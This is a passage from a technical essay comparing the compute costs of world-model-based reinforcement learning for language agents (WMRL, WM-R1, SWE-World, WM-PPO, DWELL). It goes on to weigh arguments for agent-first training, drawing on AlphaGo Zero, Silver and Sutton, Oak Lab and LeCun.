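To correct the errors, WMRL still runs the programs in about 10% of the groups, called anchor groups, and records their predicted and true scores. The first correction, Online Debiasing, fits a curve from predicted to true scores. If programs with a predicted score of 0.8 have an average true score of 0.5, the agent receives 0.5. WMRL first fits the curve when it has 200 pairs of scores and refits it after every 64 new pairs.

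The curve can be flat in places but never slopes downwards, so it can't reverse a ranking. In the example above, it could at best give the neural network and the decision tree the same score. Yang and colleagues prove that this correction shrinks the bias term towards zero, but they assume that the bias depends only on the true score and never ranks a worse program above a better one. That assumption fails if the predictor overrates one kind of program.

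The second correction, Inverse-Variance Denoising, gives the anchor groups more weight in the update because their scores contain no prediction error. The weight is 1 plus the predictor's current squared error divided by its squared error at the end of a warm-up period. It starts at about 2 and rises if the predictions get worse, up to a limit of 4. Yang and colleagues say that WMRL falls back towards ordinary training on an unpredictable task, but the limit makes this fallback partial. With one anchor group in ten, the anchors carry 18% of the total weight at the start and 31% at most.

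### A third of the GPU-hours

The agents trained on 45 competitions from MLE-Dojo. The table gives their average leaderboard percentiles on 14 other MLE-Dojo competitions and on 60 tasks from another benchmark, DSBench.

| Training | GPU-hours, 4B | MLE-Dojo, 4B | DSBench, 4B | GPU-hours, 9B | MLE-Dojo, 9B | DSBench, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 7.3 | 17.1 | — | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Every program run | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
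| Predicted scores only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions and anchors, no correction | — | 13.5 | 25.3 | — | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| With denoising | — | 14.9 | 26.2 | — | 18.0 | 31.2 |
| With debiasing | — | 15.7 | 28.1 | — | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| With both (WMRL) | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Full execution used 3.1 times as many GPU-hours as WMRL for the smaller agent and 3.4 times as many for the larger one. Predicted scores alone produced 56% to 71% of the improvement from full execution. Adding the anchor groups without correction raised the averages by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, and the two corrections, debiasing and denoising, then added 2.9 to 4.8 points. The executed programs therefore helped more by correcting the predictions than by serving as extra training data. Debiasing helped more than denoising in every column.

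It is less clear why WMRL did better than running every program. Under the theory, it should approach the same optimum, not pass it. Yang and colleagues average eight attempts at each task but give no figures for variation between training runs, so a lead of one to three points could be luck. Predicted scores might also help when all eight programs in a group crash and earn equal true scores, because a predictor may still rate one as closer to working.

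The anchor groups added only 17 GPU-hours to the smaller agent's training and 19 to the larger one's. If a tenth of the executions had taken a tenth of the extra time, the anchor groups would have added about 61 and 84 GPU-hours. All runs used identical sets of GPUs, so a few executions could probably finish while other GPUs were generating text. If so, GPUs would have spent much of the time that WMRL saved waiting for programs to finish.

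The training competitions also had the smallest datasets in each category. Programs take longer to run on larger datasets, so the saving could be greater there if the predictions stay as accurate.

Yang and colleagues also applied the same corrections to a simulated robot arm. Success rose from 37.4% before reinforcement learning to 41.2%, compared with 38.3% for ordinary GRPO. The simulator still ran every attempt, and the learned model only judged progress from images of it. The experiment therefore tested a denser reward and did not reduce the compute needed to run the environment.

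### Simulated phones and software projects

Other projects use models to generate the states as well as the score. In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026) trained an agent to operate phone apps, without using a phone or an Android simulator for the training. Code2World, a frozen model with 8 billion parameters, takes a screenshot and an action and writes a web page that looks like the next screen. A browser then renders the page, at about 1.1 seconds per screen. GPT-4o judges whether the agent has completed the task.

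| Method | Source of experience | Hours on one H200 | Success on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileGUI-RL | Live Android simulator | About 36.5 | 30.0% |
| UI-R1 | Recorded actions | 7.8 | 30.8% |
| WM-R1 | World model | 11.2 | 39.8% |

WM-R1 took 11.2 hours, less than a third as long as training with the live simulator, even though generating the screens took about 45% of that time. This total excludes the training of Code2World and the compute for GPT-4o's judgements. UI-R1 avoided the simulator with even less compute by learning from recordings, and did as well as MobileGUI-RL.

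The difference in success is harder to attribute to the training, because WM-R1's agent can also use the world model during a task to preview an action before taking it, and does so 1.8 times per task on average. Code2World's previews raised the untrained base model's success from 22.4% to 28.7%, so previews may account for some of WM-R1's lead.

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses language models in place of running code, for agents that repair software. Testing a repair normally requires a container with every library the project depends on. Developers must build and store a great many of these containers, and some projects never build. An ordinary file system still handles reading and editing, since these take little compute and a language model might invent files. One language model predicts what a program would print, and another predicts the final test report.

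Most of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's improvement on SWE-bench Verified came before reinforcement learning began. The model solved 6.2% of the problems before training, 52.0% after supervised training without containers, and 55.0% after reinforcement learning in the simulated environment. Reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 25.6% to 30.0%.

Sun and colleagues say their method reduces the infrastructure needed, but they don't compare GPU-hours. Software tests often run on ordinary processors, so predicting their output with a language model could well take more computation than running them. The method is most useful for projects that developers can't get to run in a container.

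The predictors' input also includes the correct repair, which nobody would have for a new bug. This is reasonable in training, as long as the agent can't read the repair. Using the test predictor to choose the best of eight attempts raised success to 68.2%. If its input included the correct repair at that stage too, the figure is a poor guide to how well the method would choose among repairs for a new bug.

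### Valuing actions the agent did not take

In WM-PPO, the agent trains only on episodes from the real environment. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, used the world model only to predict what would have followed a different action. They tested WM-PPO in two text environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. In ScienceWorld, it does elementary science tasks, such as mixing paints or testing whether a material conducts electricity. The reward is 1 for finishing within 40 actions and 0 otherwise, so the critic's value for a state estimates the chance of success.

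If an agent puts a dirty plate straight into the cabinet, the task fails, but nothing in the episode shows that going to the sink would have been better. WM-PPO compares alternative actions at each step. The agent samples four actions and executes the first. A world model trained on the agent's own experience predicts the next observation for each distinct action, and the critic estimates the chance of success from each predicted state. The update then makes the action with the highest estimate more likely and the others less likely. If all four actions differ, the best one receives an extra advantage of +3/4 and each of the others −1/4. The average of the four estimates is also a training target for the critic, in addition to its usual one.

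Critics make mistakes, so WM-PPO multiplies these extra signals by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how reliable similar comparisons have been. After the main episode of each task, the agent returns to three randomly chosen points, tries a different action at each, and plays on to the end. The weight rises if the actions the critic rated higher have led to better outcomes in recent tests. WM-PPO sets a separate weight for small, medium and large differences in estimated value. Late in ScienceWorld training, when the two actions had different outcomes, the critic picked the better one 84% of the time for the largest differences and was close to chance for the rest.

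In a test on ALFWorld with a fixed agent, predicted observations gave about 70% of the improvement that real ones did. The agent succeeded in 56.9% of games when it took the most common of its four sampled actions. Choosing by the critic's estimate raised this to 70.4% when the critic received the real next observations and to 66.4% when it received predicted ones. The world model was exactly right for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects, because it has no information about things like the contents of a closed cupboard.

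### Success at similar numbers of real steps

Gao and colleagues compared WM-PPO with PPO at two budgets, 160 and 256 episodes per iteration. All agents started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained briefly with PPO. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Real steps, ALFWorld | Success, ALFWorld | Real steps, ScienceWorld | Success, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
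| PPO-160 | 105,000 | 63.5% | 113,000 | 39.3% |
| PPO-256 | 150,000 | 83.1% | 156,000 | 43.8% |
| Same branches as WM-PPO, no predictions | 106,000 | 78.5% | 125,000 | 40.8% |
| Learned action values, no predictions | 100,000 | 84.4% | 133,000 | 46.1% |
| WM-PPO without the extra critic target | 97,000 | 88.4% | 130,000 | 47.2% |
| WM-PPO | 102,000 | 87.5% | 128,000 | 52.9% |

On ALFWorld, WM-PPO gained 24 points over PPO-160, and 15 of those came from the real branches alone. On ScienceWorld, the branches added only 1.5 of the 13.6 points gained, so most of the gain came from the extra signals.

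Much of the remaining gain did not depend on predicting observations. In the fourth row, a network estimates the value of each candidate action directly, without first predicting its outcome. WM-PPO without the extra critic target, the closest comparison, did only 4.0 and 1.1 points better. Evaluating actions that the agent did not take seems to have helped more than the world model itself.

### The GPU-hours needed to reach 80%

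WM-PPO used 2.7 times as many GPU-hours per iteration as PPO-160 on ALFWorld and 3.8 times as many on ScienceWorld. These are upper bounds, because Gao and colleagues counted every GPU assigned to a run, including shared ones. WM-PPO uses more compute because the agent has to write about twice as many responses, and the world model has to generate predictions and keep learning.

It is fairer to compare methods by the GPU-hours they need to reach the same success rate. The next table shows this total for 80% success on ALFWorld, calculated as the number of real steps each method needed times its average GPU-hours per step.

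| Method | Real steps to 80%, three runs | GPU-hours per 1,000 steps | Average GPU-hours to 80% | Average elapsed hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WM-PPO | 69,000, 94,000 and 97,000 | 1.09 | 94 | 14 |
| PPO-256 | 129,000, 133,000 and 141,000 | 0.37 | 49 | 10 |
| PPO-160 | 106,000, 157,000 and 158,000 | 0.39 | 54 | 17 |

WM-PPO needed 35% fewer real steps than PPO-256 but about 1.9 times as many GPU-hours. It used about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as PPO-160 but finished sooner. These figures assume that each method's GPU-hours per step stayed constant. The step counts are also approximate because the researchers measured success only every third iteration.

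CAPO and Turn-ratio PPO, two model-free refinements of PPO, apply its limits on policy changes to whole actions or turns instead of single tokens. They reached 80% after 63,000 and 64,000 real steps, fewer than any WM-PPO run. If their steps took as much compute as PPO-160's, they needed about 25 GPU-hours each, roughly a quarter of WM-PPO's total. Each figure comes from a single run.

But neither refinement worked on ScienceWorld. CAPO's training broke down at all three settings the researchers tried, and Turn-ratio PPO finished at 25.0%. A third refinement, SO-PPO, reached 45% after 97,000 steps, about as quickly as WM-PPO (94,000 to 120,000), but finished lower, at 46.5%. ALFWorld is easy enough that longer training closed the gap. With about 1.8 times as many iterations after the shared start, PPO-256 reached 90.8% and WM-PPO 88.7%. The better evidence for WM-PPO is therefore its higher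 final success on ScienceWorld.

### The price of a real step

The break-even condition explains why the two experiments had such different results. To reach 80%, WM-PPO used about 45 more GPU-hours than PPO-256 but took about 48,000 fewer real steps. It would break even if each real step took another 3.4 GPU-seconds, but ALFWorld's steps take almost no time. In WMRL, a real step can be a program that occupies a GPU for 20 minutes, about 350 times this threshold, and the prediction that replaces it takes about a second. WM-R1 is probably in between, since a phone simulator can leave a GPU idle during each action but doesn't train anything.

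WM-PPO returns to a branch point by replaying the episode's earlier actions, which Gao and colleagues leave out of their count of real steps. With the replays included, it made about as many calls to the environment per iteration as PPO-256 and needed about as many iterations to reach 80%. It would therefore save little in an environment that has slow steps and can't restore a saved state.

The other way to satisfy the condition is to use less compute for each imagined step. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced DWELL, an agent that predicts the results of its actions without generating images. It starts from a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and represents its situation as 36 vectors. One small set of added weights predicts how an action will change the vectors, and another uses the vectors to choose actions.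 The agent can therefore practise directly on predicted vectors.

Over the same training schedule, DWELL used 38% to 58% fewer GPU-hours than AdaWorld, a world model that generates images. It also used fewer GPU-hours than PPO and GRPO, which is surprising because one of the test environments was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that takes almost no compute to simulate. DWELL probably saves compute because the agent needs a large network to process a new image at each real step, while an imagined step starts from the 36 vectors.

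| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation | Average over five environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29% | 22% | 28% | 18% |
| GRPO | 21% | 19% | 73% | 28% |
| LeWorldModel | 44% | 29% | 29% | 24% |
| DWELL | 53% | 51% | 39% | 38% |

LeWorldModel, a simpler model that also avoids images, used even fewer GPU-hours than DWELL but succeeded less often. GRPO did far better at navigation. Li and colleagues suggest that the current view in navigation usually shows where to go, so imagining what comes next helps less.

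The GPU-hours measure how long each method took to finish a fixed schedule, not to reach a given success rate. They cover online training, so they may exclude the time spent initially fitting DWELL's world model, which used 5,000 recorded episodes for each of Sokoban, FrozenLake and navigation.

### Frozen and updated models

As an agent improves, it gets into situations its world model has never had to predict. When Li and colleagues froze DWELL's world model after its initial training, the agent kept up at first on Sokoban and FrozenLake, then stopped improving. Gao and colleagues found the same on ScienceWorld. Late in training, when the estimated values of actions differed most, the action with the higher estimate was the better one 53% to 64% of the time with a frozen world model, and 88% to 93% with one that kept learning. The frozen version finished at 38.7%, no better than PPO-160.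 On ALFWorld, where there is less to learn, a single run with a frozen model reached 93.4% after longer training.

WMRL and WM-R1 both avoid the compute needed to update the world model by keeping it frozen. WM-R1's training includes no real experience that could reveal the model's mistakes, and Han and Qian warn that wrong predictions, most likely for animations and live data, could teach the agent behaviour that fails on a real phone. WMRL's anchor groups provide true scores throughout training, but these can only rescale the predictions. If the agent discovers a kind of program that the frozen predictor wrongly ranks above a better one, rescaling can't correct the order.

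## The case for agent-first training

The language agents in the last section all started from networks trained to predict human text. Some researchers think future systems should learn to act first, or learn without any human data. Their best evidence comes from programs that taught themselves board games.

### A strong claim and a weak one

In agent-first training, a system learns to act towards rewards before it learns to predict human data, or instead of doing so. The strong claim is that the most capable systems will be trained this way, without any human data. The weak claim is that developers will keep pretraining on human data, but most new capability will come from later learning through interaction with an environment.

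The opposite of an agent-first system is a simulator-first one, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A simulator here is a network that can continue a text in the manner of almost anyone who might have written it, as a pretrained language model can. It learns whatever helps it predict text, and every token gives it something to learn from. An agent that learns only from reward gets no signal about anything that has not yet affected its rewards, but it uses no compute on copying human habits that don't help it succeed.

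"No human data" usually means no recordings of people. People still choose the environment and the reward, and these choices can contain a lot of human knowledge, as OpenAI's rewards for Dota 2 did.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play in 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of who will win, *v*. Before each move, a tree search like MuZero's runs 1,600 simulations and produces better move probabilities, **π**. When the game ends, the result *z* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

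$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the network to predict the winner, and the second trains it to choose the moves the search favored. The third keeps the network's weights θ small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to copy.

The search also avoids Toby Ord's limit of one bit per episode. Each game has one result, but the search gives the network a full set of move probabilities for each of about 200 positions. This extra information comes from computing what the rules of Go imply.

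After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert players. It predicted human moves better and at first played better, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of self-play.

A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the older program. Most of this rise did not depend on removing human data. AlphaGo Master started from human games and reached 4,858 with almost the same network design and training method as AlphaGo Zero. The older program had a weaker design and a different training method. AlphaGo Zero was still clearly stronger than Master, beating it by 89 games to 11. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang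 and Lin, gives too much credit to one change when it attributes the rise to removing human pretraining.

The 40-day run took about 3 × 10²³ operations, assuming 200 moves per game. It played 29 million games with 1,600 evaluations per move, and its 40-block network used about 34 billion operations per evaluation. The total is more than four times what OpenAI Five used for network updates and about a tenth of what DeepSeek-V3-Base needed for pretraining. Only about 0.2% of the operations went into updating the network, and almost all the rest went into choosing moves (*E c*_act in the cost identity).

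AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess, shogi and Go, with a separate training run for each game. It learned all three from the rules alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). It played its training games on 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, for 9 hours in chess (about 45,000 TPU-hours) and 13 days in Go (about 1.6 million TPU-hours).

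### What made board games suitable

Four conditions helped AlphaZero:

- **Known rules.** The search can look many moves ahead without any prediction error, whereas MuZero's relies on a learned model.
- **A fast, exact simulator.** Playing a move takes almost no compute, so millions of games are affordable.
- **An opponent of matching strength.** As in Dota 2, an agent that plays itself gets wins to learn from, however weak it is.
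- **A clear result.** The rules decide who won, so the agent can't exploit a faulty judge.

Few practical tasks meet all four conditions. A proof checker such as Lean provides exact rules and a clear result, but there is no opponent to match the prover's skill, so a person or program has to supply problems at the right level. In robotics, the rules are only approximately known, and in business or medicine the result may take years.

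### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI can overcome these limits by learning from data that agents generate themselves. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They expect the agents' data to improve as the agents do, and eventually to far exceed human data in quantity. A fixed procedure for generating synthetic data would soon fall behind the agent.

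"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that differ from today's language models in four ways. They would learn over one long stream of experience instead of short conversations. They would act through sensors, software and machines as well as text. Their rewards would come from measured consequences, such as exam results or a material's strength, instead of a person's opinion of an answer. They would also plan and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought.

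Silver and Sutton justify the last two changes by arguing that imitation preserves mistakes. They imagine an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem by appealing to spirits. People abandoned such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent must do the same.

The recent examples in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" support the weak claim better than the strong one. AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. R1-Zero began with a pretrained model. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that human data reduced the need for exploration and that earlier game-playing agents never progressed from simulation to open-ended problems. They think this is now possible because agents can use computers and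 learn from a wide range of real signals. They also count human feedback as part of experience, just as a dog learns only from experience, which includes its interactions with people.

In April 2025 they wrote that progress from supervised learning on human data was "demonstrably slowing", but that premise now looks weaker. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. They measure each model's error, before any reinforcement learning, in predicting unseen code from OpenAI's own codebase. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The figures show that pretraining was still improving, but not that human data itself became more useful, because better algorithms, more compute or model-generated training data could all have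 contributed.

Silver and Sutton also accept that experience can take a long time to gather. Even if AI designs a drug, its trials can't finish overnight. For such tasks, elapsed time could limit learning long before compute does.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build what he calls a "superlearner". Huang and Lin, whose venture capital firm Sequoia co-led the company's first funding round, describe the approach as "No pre-training. No imitation." The superlearner is supposed to discover everything from basic movement to new science, and to rediscover language.

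Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Three of its six new cofounders worked on AlphaStar, which depended heavily on human replays.

In June, Google Cloud (2026) announced that Ineffable would use one of its largest clusters of Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs. According to the announcement, learning from experience needs different infrastructure from learning on a fixed dataset, because the system has to generate experience, evaluate it and learn from it at the same time. In August, Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment programme, said it would invest in Ineffable alongside the British Business Bank. Sovereign AI also gives the companies it backs access to the UK's largest AI supercomputers.

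None of these announcements includes experimental results, a GPU count or an estimate of the compute a superlearner would need. Stanciuc wrote in June that the company had no product. The funding shows that investors take the strong claim seriously, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

### Oak Lab

Sutton has founded a different company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In an interview with Sequoia, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they explain their plans and object mainly that a language model's weights stop changing once it is in use. Javed does not object to pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards, and Sutton says prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends". Oak Lab's plans therefore do not depend on the strong claim.

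Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every model of it is a rough approximation that needs constant correction. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Engineers would have to understand the problem before they could generate the right training data, but the drone could collect its own data by flying.

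The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers have to keep finding and fixing the simulator's mistakes. He thinks agents should train in simulators that they learn and correct themselves. Experiments with DWELL and WM-PPO give this some support, since on harder tasks both agents did worse when their world models stopped learning.

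MuZero and TD-MPC2 both learn a model and then plan with it. Sutton therefore goes too far when he says that nobody in the field has done this, though he allows that there may be counterexamples. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system plans this way with abstractions it discovered for itself, such as taking a flight between two cities instead of moving one muscle at a time, which is easier to defend.

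Continual learning is difficult because an update on one new example can damage what a network already knows. Oak Lab's first remedy is to learn a separate learning rate for each weight, so that most weights hardly move. The second is to keep adding units with random weights during training, which resembles BBF's partial resets. Javed says that developers would have to train a new language model from scratch to use these methods, because they could not simply apply them to an existing one. The methods would therefore save compute only later, if continual learning replaced repeated retraining. Sutton expects people to copy trained agents and let each copy keep learning, which would spread the initial compute over many agents, much as pretraining does now.

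Their target is a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts within five to ten years. Sutton reasons that hardware improves a hundredfold in ten years, so 2,000 watts should be enough today. The same rate would give only a tenfold improvement in five years. The 2,000-watt figure is optimistic for current GPUs, because at one byte per parameter the weights alone would fill 13 H100s, which draw about 9,000 watts at full load.

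### The case for starting with human data

In the same interview, Alfred Lin of Sequoia raised the opposing argument that people have accumulated 10,000 years of knowledge, and that students learn it much faster in school than they could from experience. Javed agreed that agents should learn from human culture, but as one part of their experience.

Much of this knowledge can't be worked out from first principles. An agent can't learn through self-play what an English word means, what a contract requires or which functions a software library provides. It would have to learn these things from people or their writing. If it asked people instead of reading, each answer would take a real environment step and some of a person's time.

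Human data also makes early success likely enough for reinforcement learning to begin, as it did for R1-Zero. Many later projects can share one pretraining run.

Better human data has saved compute too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using different combinations of datasets and model designs dating from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets cut the compute needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better model designs. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations and the tests were fairly easy, so the ratio could differ for large models.

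Advocates of the strong claim reply that starting from human data may also limit how good an agent becomes. Han and colleagues make this argument for language models. The Go results partly support both sides. AlphaGo Master started from human games and still became far stronger than any person, but AlphaGo Zero finished about 330 Elo points higher. The two programs also differed in training time and hand-designed inputs, so the gap can't be attributed to human data alone.

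### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun agrees with Sutton that language models lack much of what intelligence requires and that agents should plan with world models. But he wants agents to learn those models mainly by watching. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that learning from reward takes far too many attempts, some of them dangerous, whereas video offers something to predict at every moment.

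His proposed network does not predict pixels. An encoder *E* turns what the agent sees before and after an action *a* into two lists of numbers, and a predictor *P* learns to get from the first to the second by minimising

$$\lVert P(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

The network can ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves. EfficientZero's consistency loss works in a similar way. An encoder can reach zero error by giving every scene the same numbers, so training has to prevent this. To act, the agent searches for a sequence of actions with a low predicted cost. Reinforcement learning has only a small role.

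In 2024 LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times the amount of text used to train the largest language models of the time. Most of those bytes are redundant, so the comparison is a poor measure of how much useful information each source contains.

A better test is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), by Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot recordings. The system could pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories from which it had no training data. Planning took about 16 seconds per action. The approach needed little robot data, but it moved much of the compute into video training and planning. It also relied on recordings made by people, so it isn't evidence for learning from reward alone or for learning from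 text first.

### What each position predicts

| Position | Prediction about compute | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claim (Ineffable Intelligence) | Learning without human data eventually takes less total compute than pretraining plus reinforcement learning, or keeps improving after the other approach stops | Agents without human data continue to need more compute outside games and exact simulators, and level off no higher |
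| Weak claim (Silver and Sutton's essay) | A growing share of compute goes into interaction, and most new capability comes from it | With the same reinforcement learning, better pretraining accounts for most new gains |
| Continual learning (Oak Lab) | An agent that keeps updating its weights needs less compute over its life than one that developers repeatedly retrain | A fixed model with written notes and occasional retraining adapts as well with less compute |
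| Human data first | Pretraining saves more reinforcement learning than it costs, even when one project pays for all of it | An agent with a random start matches a pretrained one across many tasks with less total compute |
| Learning by observation (LeCun) | Most compute goes into learning from video, and new tasks need few real steps | Video training fails to reduce real steps, or a text-first or reward-only system learns physical tasks with less compute |

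The word "eventually" makes the strong claim hard to disprove, because an advocate can always ask for more compute or a better environment. A published forecast of the compute needed to learn a particular skill would make the claim easier to test.

### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

New figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are relevant to the weak claim. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, gives the losses alongside scores on a combined index of capability tests.

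| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies measured loss on different data, so only models from the same company can be compared. The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while pretraining loss barely changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning, which is consistent with the weak claim. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. However, the newer Claude models improved on both measures, so pretraining may have contributed substantially to their gains. We can't use these figures to test the strong claim, because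 all of the models started from human data.

Kaplan also argues that algorithmic progress, more than extra compute, has driven the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, a limit about 30 times the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there notes that the largest Claude models could still have used more. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

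Algorithms are improving quickly, so it is risky to dismiss agent-first training because of the compute it needs today. Pretraining benefits from better algorithms too, so this progress does not favour agent-first training in particular. Reducing the compute per attempt also helps little when an agent has to find its first reward by blind search. If the agent must get a series of two-way choices right, with no feedback until all of them are correct, a thousandfold reduction lets it handle only about ten more choices. The strong claim for agent-first training therefore needs agents that explore better, or environments in which early success is likely without human examples.
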